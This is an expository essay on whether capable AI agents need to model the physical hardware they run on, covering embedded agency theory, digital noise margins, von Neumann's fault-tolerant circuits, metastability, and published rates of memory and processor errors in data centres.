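# Whether advanced agents must model the physical hardware beneath their own software

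## The question, and what it would mean for an agent to model its hardware

Programmers describe a computer as an abstract machine, which is a set of states and the permitted steps between them. This description leaves out voltages, heat and particles. The computer itself is a physical object that engineers have built to follow the description almost all the time. A program that makes decisions can reason about its own workings using only the abstract machine, or it can also model the physical hardware. Theorists of artificial agents disagree about whether a very capable agent needs to model the hardware. The answer affects how certain such an agent can be of anything, how it should plan, and how much weight to give a safety argument that assumes the program runs as written.

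### Agents outside and inside their world

The best-known theoretical model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for the action at step k, where m is the last step the agent cares about:

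$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program for a universal computer U and represents one hypothesis about the environment. The last sum runs over the programs that turn the agent's actions into a given string of observations and rewards, and it weights each program by its length ℓ(q) in bits, so that shorter programs count for more. The alternating sums and maxima then average over the possible observations and rewards and select the best action at every later step.

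Nothing in AIXI's formula represents whatever computes it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, because it assumes that its own policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can affect it. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think his own mind runs inside the game.

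An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and is made of the same physical stuff. Any robot or data centre fits this description. According to Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), such an agent therefore has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and has parts that resemble the parts of everything else.

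Making AIXI computable does not make it embedded. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a predictor that considers only environments whose programs run for at most t steps per turn. To weigh all these environments, the predictor itself must run for more than t steps, and so must any universe that computes it. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. No evidence can raise that probability, because Bayesian updating only multiplies the starting probability by some factor.

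Soares also describes a game whose outcome depends on the heat an agent's computation produces. The agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box and take ten. Cracking it means reversing a hash (recovering an input from a scrambled fingerprint of it), which takes a huge amount of computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. No environment in Hutter's framework reproduces this game, because environments there receive only the agent's actions, not the heat produced in computing them. So an agent can need to know something about its hardware even when the hardware computes perfectly. It may not need to know much, though, since a rough figure for heat per operation would be enough to play well.

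Attempts to bring AIXI inside its world have had mixed results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives one reason for trying: AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct fix, which uses a single distribution to predict both the agent's actions and the environment's replies, as though the same laws produced both. They prove that for some action sequences this predictor fails even in a very simple environment that just repeats the agent's last action. They do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence, and a standard rescaling of the probabilities restores learning when the environment is deterministic. They view reflective AIXI more favourably because its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself, but it still assumes unlimited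 computation.

None of these repairs involves hardware error. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) comes closest to including it, because its environment computes the agent and can modify it. In the most extreme version, the agent is just some bits on the environment's tape, so the environment could overwrite one of them while the agent is computing. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The formal work can accommodate hardware but doesn't settle how much of it an agent should represent.

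### Models at several levels

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* notes that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." No embedded agent can therefore model the world in every detail, because the model would have to include every detail of the agent itself.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent copes by using a multi-level world model. This is like having several Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities) that describe the same world with different degrees of accuracy. Because the agent has limited processing power, it has to use the less accurate ones most of the time and decide when to switch to a more accurate one. The levels do not line up perfectly, so the agent has to translate between them, and sometimes they contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since the less accurate model is known to be an approximation, or it may be a sign that one of the models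 is seriously wrong. Demski and Garrabrant think standard probability theory does not give a very good account of how to tell which.

A computer is an unusually orderly stack of such levels. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, describes each layer, from a Python program down through its interpreter and the machine code to the circuits, as a subset of the behaviours open to the layer below. He concludes that any claim about what software does depends on the hardware, but grants that a useful abstraction can still hold when the layers beneath it vary. Both points seem right, but they leave open the practical question of when an agent should model a lower level. An agent that adds 2 and 3 and reads back 7 has a good reason to examine the level below, but most faults don't give it such a clear reason.

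To model its hardware, an agent has to connect its own computation with physical things. Learning a model of the world that includes oneself is called naturalized induction, and it is an unsolved problem. Soares asks, without answering, which environments count as containing a given algorithm, how to score an agent's learning when the environment can act on the agent's internals, and how to favour simple worlds when the candidates are whole possible realities. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one possible structure, in which the agent separates what it knows of itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that links the two. They are not sure it is the right structure, and remark that babies hardly seem to learn this way.

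For example, an agent might find by introspection that one of its variables, stored in a memory cell, holds a 1. Its physical hypotheses mention capacitors and charge but no variables. The bridging hypothesis that links the two might be that the variable holds a 1 whenever the charge on a certain capacitor exceeds a certain level. An agent that can revise this hypothesis can also consider that the charge may have drained away, so that the 1 it remembers writing is now a 0. If the agent knows only its abstract machine, it in effect treats the link as certain and never revises it.

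### Three hardware leaks

A hardware leak is a physical effect that makes a computer behave in a way its abstract machine rules out or does not describe.

A cosmic ray, or an alpha particle from radioactive decay, can strike a memory cell and turn a stored 0 into a 1. In the abstract machine, a cell changes only when the program writes to it.

Dynamic memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. In an effect called Rowhammer, rapid, repeated access to one row of cells makes charge leak in a neighbouring row until bits there flip. A program can therefore change memory it never addressed, and security researchers have demonstrated exploits that use this to gain privileges the system is meant to deny.

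A timing leak lets an observer learn data that a program never outputs by measuring how long its operations take. These leaks usually occur through the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A quick access shows that something used the same data recently.

Unlike the particle and Rowhammer, which both produce a wrong value somewhere, a timing leak leaves every value correct, so an agent could recheck all its results and find no error. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) traces such leaks to the way a processor hides its inner state from programs. In its account, many hidden states correspond to a single visible one, and side channels arise from the differences between those hidden states.

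### Four grades of hardware model

Whether an agent counts as modelling its hardware depends on how much of the hardware it represents. At the lowest grade, the agent has no model and assumes that every step comes out as the program prescribes. At the next, it assigns a single error rate, say one chance in a trillion that any given step goes wrong. Storing this rate takes almost no memory, yet it removes the fatal assumption that errors have zero probability. A single rate suits stray particles fairly well, since they strike regardless of what the program is doing, but it suits Rowhammer badly because the chance of an error there depends on the program's pattern of memory access. It also leaves out timing.

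A fault model lists the ways hardware may fail, often with rates, and the agent uses it in place of the full physics. An entry for Rowhammer might be that bits can flip in any memory row whose neighbour the program has activated more than a set number of times since the last refresh. Security researchers have built a similar model for timing. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against the Spectre attack, calls it a leakage model and defines it as a statement of exactly what an attacker can observe. The survey recommends models that do not depend on particular hardware, so that a guarantee carries over from one machine to another.

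Spectre is a good test of how far a list can go. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next, runs ahead, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache. Two papers model this behavior without representing transistors. Colvin and Winter (2020), in *An abstract semantics of speculative execution for reasoning about security vulnerabilities*, add an abstract cache to the machine's state and build speculation into the programming language. *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era* (2019) defines an abstract processor that fetches, executes and retires instructions, with speculation included, and the accompanying tool found several Spectre bugs in real code.

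This is strong evidence that an agent can account for a hardware leak while keeping its model abstract. But a fault model covers only the faults its designers thought to include. Before Spectre, cryptographers already had a discipline called constant-time programming, in which code neither branches on secrets nor lets secret data determine which memory it accesses. This is enough to stop timing leaks on simple processors but not on processors that speculate, and the models that include speculation came after researchers announced Spectre in 2018.

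At the highest grade, the agent models the charge, heat and particles in its own circuits. No agent can model all of that, so in practice this grade means being able to work out a physical description of some small part when the coarser models fail. Even that description could be wrong. Soares points out that the Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries.

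### What the two sides claim

Much of the dispute is about how detailed the agent's model of its hardware must be. Hardly anyone would object to requiring a single error rate, and no agent could model the complete physics. The disagreement is about what lies between, specifically whether a fixed fault model is enough or the agent must also be able to investigate the hardware beneath that model and add to it.

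The argument for modeling the hardware is that every belief and score in the agent is a state of a physical device, and that device can do things its abstract description rules out. An agent that trusts the abstraction completely cannot discover those things from any amount of evidence, and it will conclude that the world is strange rather than that its own memory is wrong. A stronger search may make this problem worse, because it examines more candidates and may more often find the rare ones for which the device does not behave as described.

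Their opponents argue that engineers design computers so that physical detail stops mattering, for instance by giving every signal a margin against noise, whereas people model the weather coarsely because they can do no better. In their view, an agent can handle the rare errors that remain with an error rate, a short fault model and some repetition of important calculations. Simulating its own transistors would take time away from modelling everything else, where its errors are likely to be far larger.

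### A running example

A very simple agent is enough to compare the two positions. It predicts the world that each possible plan would bring about, scores that world with a utility function (which gives better worlds higher numbers), and picks the plan with the highest score. Let S(w) be the value of world w under the specification, the exact mathematical statement of what the program should compute. Let H(w) be the number that the machine actually returns for w. The designers want the plan that leads to the highest S, but the agent picks the one that leads to the highest H.

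H and S agree for nearly every world, and the utility function's code has no bugs and is exactly what the programmers wrote. Suppose that S always lies between 0 and 1, but that the description of one peculiar world, w\*, makes the scoring program access memory in a pattern that disturbs a neighbouring row, so that the machine returns 999,999,999. An agent with no hardware model concludes that w\* is the best world it has ever evaluated, because it treats H and S as the same function.

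That version is easy to catch because the number is out of range. It is harder to catch an error that changes a plan's score from 0.2 to 0.97 when the best correctly scored plan gets 0.93. A stray particle could cause this too, but a second run would then almost certainly return 0.2. Under Rowhammer, a second run on the same chips may well return 0.97 again. An agent that assumes a single error rate and treats errors as independent would take the agreement between the two runs as near proof that the score is correct. An agent that included Rowhammer in its fault model would have a reason to try a different machine.

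## How noisy circuits produce reliable bits

The case for trusting the abstract machine starts with how engineers handle electrical noise. A wire in a computer carries a voltage rather than an exact zero or one, and that voltage shifts with temperature, the current that nearby circuits draw, and small differences between transistors. Engineers still get billions of gates (the small circuits that combine bits) to behave almost exactly as a program prescribes. Because of their methods, an error that turns a score of 0.2 into 0.97 is very rare, and the limits of those methods determine which errors can still occur.

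### From voltages to bits

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction*, a lecture on computer design, begins with a machine that represents the brightness of each point in a picture by a voltage, from 0 volts for black to 1 volt for white. The machine passes the picture through a chain of blocks, some of which copy the voltage V while others invert it to 1 − V. With an even number of inverters, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred. Each block adds a small error ε, and the next block cannot remove it because V + ε is also a valid voltage, representing a slightly different brightness.

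These errors add up along the chain. If each of 100 blocks adds an independent random error of about 10 millivolts, the total is typically about 100 millivolts, or a tenth of the whole range. If the errors are all in the same direction, they total about 1 volt, which is the whole range, and the picture is lost.

The digital abstraction treats ranges of voltage as exact zeros and ones. Engineers can leave a forbidden zone between the two ranges, where a gate may respond to a voltage in any way. This lets cheap, imprecise circuits tell a 0 from a 1, whereas a single threshold between 0 and 1 would require slower, more expensive circuits to classify voltages near it. But a gate might output a 0 at the edge of its range, and even slight noise on the wire could then push the voltage into the forbidden zone.

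The remedy is to hold a gate's outputs to a stricter standard than its inputs, which takes four thresholds. MIT's *Static Discipline* defines them as follows:

- V_OL is the highest voltage that a gate may output as a 0.
- V_IL is the highest voltage that a gate must read as a 0.
- V_IH is the lowest voltage that a gate must read as a 1.
- V_OH is the lowest voltage that a gate may output as a 1.

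The noise margin is the amount of disturbance a signal can take between two gates and still be read as the same bit. In transistor-transistor logic, the classic family of 5-volt chips, a gate must output a 0 at 0.4 volts or less (V_OL) and read any input up to 0.8 volts (V_IL) as a 0. It must output a 1 at 2.4 volts or more (V_OH) and read any input of at least 2.0 volts (V_IH) as a 1. The margin is V_IL − V_OL for a 0 and V_OH − V_IH for a 1, so both margins are 0.4 volts. If a gate sends a 0 at 0.4 volts and noise raises it to 0.75, the next gate must still read a 0. If that gate copies the bit, it must then output 0.4 volts or less.

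The static discipline requires a gate with valid inputs to produce a valid and correct output within a stated time. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that the rule extends to whole circuits without loops by working forward from the inputs. If the first gates receive valid bits, they pass valid bits to the next ones, and so on to the outputs. The time limit for the whole circuit is the sum of the limits along its slowest path. The argument works for a circuit of any size, so a processor's designers can reason about zeros and ones and ignore voltages, as long as the noise on every wire stays within the margin.

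### Why a gate must amplify

A gate must amplify to meet these thresholds. On the 5-volt chips, for example, a buffer, which is a gate that copies its input, must output at most 0.4 volts when its input is 0.8 volts, and at least 2.4 volts when its input is 2.0 volts. Its output therefore rises by at least 2.0 volts while its input rises by only 1.2, so a plot of output voltage against input voltage must have a slope greater than 1 somewhere between those two inputs.

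Any gate's output may feed any other gate's input, so inputs and outputs must share the same 0-to-5-volt range. A curve that is steep in the middle of that range has to be flatter towards the ends. For example, inputs between 0 and 0.8 volts must all produce outputs between 0 and 0.4 volts.

A gate reduces noise at the flat ends of its input-output curve. Where the slope is 0.1, a disturbance of 0.3 volts at the input becomes 0.03 volts at the output, and a second such gate reduces it to 0.003 volts. An analog copying block has a slope of 1 throughout, so it passes on every disturbance at full size. A chain of devices with slopes below 1 throughout would shrink the disturbances, but it would also shrink the difference between a 0 and a 1 until the two were indistinguishable. Signal restoration, in which a gate outputs a cleaner 0 or 1 than it received, therefore requires a curve that is steep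 in the middle and flat at the ends.

Resistors, capacitors and inductors can't produce such a curve, because they respond linearly. Lecture slides from MIT (2023) add that cancelling noise takes active components, which inject energy into the system. The slides compare a two-stage analog chain with a two-stage digital one. In the analog chain, the first disturbance passes through both stages and adds to the second disturbance. In the digital chain, each stage cancels the disturbance it receives, so only the latest one is present.

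Restoration can also hide errors, which matters for an agent's view of itself. If a disturbance is large enough to carry a 0 past the forbidden zone, the next gate reads it as a 1 and outputs a clean 1. A few gates later, the voltage shows no trace of the error. Although disturbances don't accumulate along a digital chain, the chance that at least one has flipped the bit grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates.

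Some parts of a computer, such as dynamic memory, restore bits only at intervals. The machine restores the charge in a memory cell only when it reads or refreshes the cell's row, and Rowhammer can flip bits between those times. Restoration also doesn't prevent timing leaks, because it protects only the values of bits.

### How quickly errors fall as margins grow

No margin is wide enough for every conceivable disturbance. A margin works because large disturbances are usually much rarer than small ones. Many small independent causes, such as the thermal motion of electrons, add up to Gaussian noise, whose sizes follow the bell curve. For this kind of noise, the chance that a disturbance exceeds k standard deviations in the harmful direction is approximately

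$$P(k) \approx \frac{e^{-k^2/2}}{k\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Because the exponent contains the square of k, a modest increase in k makes errors far less likely. Suppose the margin is 0.4 volts and the noise has a standard deviation of 50 millivolts, so the margin is 8 standard deviations wide. The chance of an error is then about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per event. If engineers reduce the noise to 40 millivolts, the margin is 10 standard deviations wide and the chance falls to about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

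Computers perform so many operations that this difference determines whether they are usable. A billion gates that each switch a billion times a second produce 10¹⁸ switching events a second.

| Margin, in standard deviations | Chance of error per event | Errors at 10¹⁸ events a second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | about a billion a second |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 600 a second |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | one in a day and a half |
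| 12 | 2 × 10⁻³³ | one in 18 million years |

The best quantitative argument for leaving noise out of an agent's model is that designers can achieve near-perfect reliability by making the margin 50% wider. An agent that modelled the thermal noise in its own gates would learn almost nothing it could use.

The argument depends on the noise being Gaussian and independent from one event to the next, and real noise need not be either. MIT OpenCourseWare lists other sources of noise, including voltage drops along conductors, coupling between neighbouring wires, sudden changes in current, and small manufacturing differences between devices. Many of these come from the circuit's normal operation, so the noise on a wire can depend on what the surrounding circuits are computing. The same computation may therefore produce the same harmful disturbance each time it runs.

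Manufacturing differences alone can invalidate the figures in the table. If one of the billion gates in the machine with margins of 10 standard deviations had a margin of only 7, its chance of error would be about 10⁻¹² per event. Switching a billion times a second, that gate would make an error about every 13 minutes, far more often than all the other gates combined.

A rare disturbance of a different kind has a similar effect. If one event in 10²⁰ included a disturbance large enough to cross any practical margin, the machine would make an error every 100 seconds, and widening the margin from 10 to 12 standard deviations would barely help. So the table shows that ordinary thermal noise is a solved problem, and that most errors in a well-designed machine will have other causes, whose frequency has to be measured.

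### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

Noise margins make each gate reliable. The mathematician John von Neumann considered a harder case in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which were published as a book chapter in 1956. He asked whether one could build a reliable machine from bad gates that nobody can improve.

Von Neumann assumed that every gate gives the wrong output with the same probability e, independently of everything else. Without correction, these errors build up until the output is useless. If a one-bit memory feeds its output back into itself on each cycle, its advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by (1 − 2e)ˢ after s cycles. When e is 0.005, half of the advantage is gone after about 70 cycles, and the bit is practically random after 500. Von Neumann worried that the results of long computations would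 become irrelevant in this sense, no longer connected to the question.

His remedy uses majority gates, which take three inputs and output whichever value at least two of them share. Run the same computation three times and feed the three results into a majority gate. Suppose each result is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3h²(1 − h) + h³, which equals 3h² − 2h³. The gate's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

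$$h' = e + (1-2e)(3h^2 - 2h^3)$$

With e = 0.01 and a starting error of 10%, repeating the step lowers the error to 3.7%, then 1.4%, until it settles near 1.03%. It can't fall below 1% because the last gate fails that often. With e = 0.2 and the same start, the error rises to 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and approaches 50%, where the output carries no information.

Majority gates can keep a signal reliable only if e, the chance that a gate fails, is below 1/6. This threshold comes from the slope of the curve at h = 1/2, where the signal's error rate h makes it pure chance. The slope at that point is 1.5 × (1 − 2e). If it is greater than 1, each majority gate moves the error rate further from one half, towards a reliable signal. If it is 1 or less, every signal drifts back to chance. The voltages had to meet the same condition, with a steep middle and flat ends, but here it applies to probabilities.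 Von Neumann compared this to electrical circuits in which some vacuum tubes perform the logic while others amplify.

A majority gate corrects errors only when its three inputs are supposed to agree. In the gates that do the computing, the inputs carry different bits, and errors add up. Von Neumann's construction allowed for those gates, but it worked only when each gate's error probability e was below 0.0073, and it roughly tripled the number of gates for each further step in the computation. He calculated that 160 steps would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates, which is somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

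His second construction needs far fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and counts the bundle as a 1 if at least 93% are on, and as a 0 if at most 7% are. After each logical operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and combines them so that a bundle that is mostly on becomes more nearly all on. This works for e below 0.0107.

Von Neumann calculated that if gates fail once in 200 operations, a bundled operation malfunctions with a probability of 2.7% with 1,000 wires, 4 in a million with 5,000 and 1.6 in ten billion with 10,000. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and that 25% more wires would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He considered bundles this large impractical for the technology of his day, but perhaps not for the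 nervous system, whose components are much smaller.

The scheme's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, as von Neumann acknowledged. The shuffling is meant to keep errors on different wires unrelated. Without it, a machine with feedback can preserve its mistakes and even amplify them. He also called the constant error rate unrealistic, because a gate's chance of failing may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings, and on which gate it is. A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent components fail together, can make the majority gate output the wrong value. If a shared fault flips all three inputs once in a thousand operations, the output will be wrong at least about that often, however reliable the individual gates are.

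The abstract machine can run on surprisingly unreliable parts, and its designer needs only one number about each part's physics. But whether the parts fail independently depends on how they share power, wiring, heat and manufacturing defects, so an agent can't determine this by reasoning about its program.

In 1948 von Neumann objected to models of computing that leave out error, and the introduction to his 1952 lectures suggests that he had not changed his mind. There he calls error an essential part of the process and his own treatment of it unsatisfactory, and he says that a proper theory would be thermodynamic. In the discussion of *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader notes the 1948 objection but guesses that von Neumann later dropped it, since his construction can make error small enough to ignore.

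### How much noise is too much, and what correction costs

In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Hajek and Weller (1991) later proved that 1/6 is the exact limit on the gate error rate for formulas made of three-input gates. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Below the limit, some formula computes any given function with an error rate safely under one half. At or above it, no choice of three-input gates achieves this, so von Neumann's majority gate was already the best one for preserving a bit.

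Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise, because a majority vote over more inputs has a steeper response curve at the midpoint. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) derives the exact noise limit for every odd number of inputs, which is about 23% for five inputs. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majority gates of any order.

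Most digital logic uses gates with fewer inputs. A NAND gate has two, outputs 0 only when both are 1, and can serve as the sole building block for any circuit. Evans and Pippenger, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, a paper that shares its title with Hajek and Weller's, showed that formulas of NAND gates can compute reliably if e is below

$$\frac{3-\sqrt{7}}{4} \approx 0.0886$$

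and cannot if it is above. A NAND gate that receives two copies of the same bit inverts it, so two layers of such gates return the original bit and can also clean it. Evans and Pippenger found that this pair of layers has two stable levels, one for 0 and one for 1, only while (1 − e)(1 − 2e) is greater than 3/4. Setting the two sides equal and solving for e gives the limit.

*Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) extended the limit to formulas of any two-input gates, even with perfect inputs. It also reports a conjecture that the same limit applies to ordinary circuits, in which one output may feed many gates. For ordinary circuits of two-input gates, however, the bound listed in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) rules out reliable computation only when noise exceeds about 14.6%.

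The proofs that reach these exact limits make the odd assumption that every gate fails with probability exactly e. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable." The constructions use some errors to cancel others, and Evans and Pippenger point out that their formulas may become less accurate for certain inputs if the gates improve. Unger (2010) finds the assumption unsatisfactory, since a manufacturer who can only make unreliable gates would have to make them all fail at exactly the same rate. Dropping the assumption loses little in practice, because according to Hajek and Weller, three-input gates can have varying error rates as long as those rates stay below about 8.4%.

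Correction also requires extra gates. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) reviews earlier results showing that noisy networks need at most a logarithmic factor more gates than perfect ones for every function, and at least that for some functions. For a network of a million gates, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, which the proofs multiply by some constant. Pippenger showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, does need the logarithmic factor. *On a lower bound for the redundancy of reliable networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) proves this after finding fault with an argument from 1977.

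The time that error correction adds is less certain. For three-input gates that fail once in a thousand operations, Hajek and Weller report that a machine can compute reliably if about 31% of its stages do correction, while the best proven lower bound is 0.2%.

Noise margins can reduce a gate's error rate to one in 10²⁰ operations, many orders of magnitude below the 9% and 17% limits, so designers rarely need von Neumann's bundles in ordinary logic. The theory shows that a machine can in principle be much more reliable than its parts, provided the parts do not fail together.

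### Decisions that can take too long

Even wide noise margins cannot prevent one kind of failure. The static discipline covers gates whose inputs are valid, but outside signals, such as those from a keyboard, network card or sensor, can change at any moment because they are not synchronized with the computer's clock.

A flip-flop is a circuit that samples its input at each tick of the clock and holds the result as a bit. If the input changes at almost exactly the same moment as the tick, the flip-flop can become metastable, and its output hovers between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) explains that any flip-flop can do this. Engineers often demonstrate it with two clocks that run at slightly different frequencies. The problem now occurs within chips as well as with outside devices, because modern chips contain several regions with separate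 clocks and pass signals between them. Trade coverage such as Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) still treats metastability at these crossings as unavoidable.

A voltage in the forbidden zone can cause errors because two gates fed by the flip-flop's output may read it differently, one as a 0 and the other as a 1. The abstract machine has no state in which a single bit has both values, so it can't describe what the computer does next.

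Engineers reduce the risk by waiting. Slides from Blended Integrated Circuit Systems (2010) show why this works. A metastable flip-flop starts with some small voltage V₀ away from its balance point, and its own amplification makes this grow as V₀e^(t/τ), where τ is a time constant of the circuit. To remain undecided after a time t_r, the flip-flop must have started extremely close to balance, and the range of starting voltages that are close enough shrinks in proportion to e^(−t_r/τ). The input must therefore have changed within a similarly shrinking window around the clock tick. Multiplying that window by the number of ticks and the number of input changes per second gives the failure rate, and its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF). University of Washington's *Calculating probability of failure* gives the formula:

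$$\text{MTBF} = \frac{e^{t_r/\tau}}{T_0 \, f \, a}$$

Here f is the clock frequency, a is the number of input changes per second, and T₀ is a constant that engineers fit to the particular flip-flop. The course gives typical values of 0.4 seconds for T₀ and 1.5 nanoseconds for τ. With a 10-megahertz clock and an input that changes 100,000 times a second, a circuit that allows 40 nanoseconds for settling fails about once a second. Allowing 80 nanoseconds reduces the failure rate to about once in 11,500 years.

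The same exponential makes reliability sensitive to τ. If a change in temperature or supply voltage raised τ from 1.5 to 2 nanoseconds and left T₀ unchanged, the mean time between failures would fall from 11,500 years to about a week. Failure rates also add across a system, so a machine with a thousand of the original circuits would fail about every 11.5 years.

A synchronizer is a circuit that brings an outside signal into step with the clock. Beer, Cox and colleagues (2014) note in *Variability of Multistage Synchronizers* that designers often use several stages for high reliability. Each stage gives the signal most of another clock period to settle.

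No finite wait reduces the risk to zero. *Buridan's Principle* (2016), by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, explains why. It is named after the old story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it can't choose. Suppose the ass reaches the left bale within an hour if it starts far enough to the left, and the right bale if it starts far enough to the right. Its position after an hour is a continuous function of its starting point, so as the starting point moves from left to right, the position after an hour must pass through every point between the bales. From some range of starting points, the ass is therefore still between the bales after an hour. Allowing it a day narrows the range but can't eliminate it.

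Lamport's general principle is that nothing can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a fixed time. For the flip-flop, the continuous input is the moment at which the signal changes, and the deadline is the next tick of the clock. Random noise does not help, because a jolt that knocks one flip-flop off its balance point can push another onto it. A designer could instead drop the deadline and let the circuit take as long as it needs.

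The argument depends on physical processes being continuous. Lamport defends this premise by pointing out that physicists use continuous laws, such as Schrödinger's equation, to explain even apparent jumps like the separate lines in an atom's spectrum.

For an agent with sensors or a network connection, metastability can cause a hardware error even if every part works as designed. The agent can represent this risk with a single failure rate, as long as the temperature and voltage stay within the range for which engineers measured τ.

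## How often real machines depart from their programs

Companies that run large fleets of computers have measured how often errors occur. Their published rates are hard to compare because some are for memory modules with any error, some are for processors that fail a test, and others are for interrupted jobs. None of these rates is the chance that a particular result is wrong, which is what an agent needs to know.

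That chance depends on the kind of departure. A random fault, such as a particle strike, can hit any machine at any moment and is unlikely to recur when the machine repeats the calculation. A recurring fault comes from a defective component that repeatedly gets certain calculations wrong. In a fault-free departure, every component works as designed but the program still returns a result its author did not expect, for instance because the machine added the same numbers in a different order.

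### Memory and storage

Herault's lecture slides on error detection cite a 2009 study of Google's data centres in which 8% of memory modules had at least one error each year. Servers store extra bits with their data, called an error-correcting code (ECC), which typically let the memory repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. Herault also cites a supercomputer whose operators had switched this protection off and recorded thousands of memory faults. In many of these faults, two bits flipped at the same time, which would almost never happen if bits flipped independently.

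*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives older results for disks. In 2007 the physics laboratory CERN wrote roughly 97 petabytes of data over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or about one byte in a billion. The storage company NetApp studied 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and found more than 400,000 blocks of data that no longer matched their checksums (short numbers computed from the data to reveal changes). The disk controllers had missed about 30,000 of these.

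Checksums and ECC work because the machine is supposed to read back exactly what it wrote. A processor that multiplies two numbers has no earlier copy of the answer to compare with, so errors in calculation are much harder to notice.

### Defective processors

In 2021 Google and Meta both reported processors that sometimes gave wrong results without raising any error signal, which is called silent data corruption. A core is one of the several processing units on a chip, and *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) calls the faulty ones at Google "mercurial cores". The paper puts the rate at a few such cores per several thousand machines. It is unclear whether "machines" means processors or whole servers, and the figure doesn't measure how often a faulty core makes a mistake.

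Some of these mistakes were consistent. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes Hochschild on a core that encrypted data wrongly, so that only the same core could decrypt it. A program that tested its encryption by decrypting the result on that core would not have detected the error.

Meta's report described hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. In its best-known case, a machine sometimes miscalculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recounts this case and adds that such errors can take months to debug.

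Wang and colleagues carried out the first large quantitative study, at Alibaba Cloud. Over 32 months they tested more than a million processors with 633 programs from the chip manufacturer, and the manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor they reported. They found faults in 3.61 processors per 10,000. The rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across chip designs, and newer designs were no more reliable.

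Alibaba found about 90% of the faulty processors before putting them into service. Regular tests in production found faults in another 0.348 per 10,000 processors, or about one in 29,000, and some of these had already passed several rounds of tests. An agent running on well-tested hardware should therefore expect fewer defects than the overall rate suggests. The true rate could still be higher than 0.348 per 10,000, because Wang and colleagues also found defects that the manufacturer's tests could not detect.

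About half of the faulty processors had a single bad core. In the rest, every core was affected, and cores on one chip could fail the same test at rates that differed by several orders of magnitude. Some faults appeared only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Of the 27 processors studied closely, 19 made calculation errors. The other 8 did not always keep data consistent between cores, a fault that only tests running several threads at once could reveal.

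How a company tests also affects the rate it reports. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares two methods at Meta, one that tests machines while they work and one that takes them out of service. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, the tests on working machines would find 70% of the corruption within 15 days, and only the out-of-service tests would find the rest. This makes small differences between companies' rates hard to interpret. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, gives a rounded figure of one defective processor in 1,000 across Google, Meta and Alibaba, nearly three times Alibaba's own rate.

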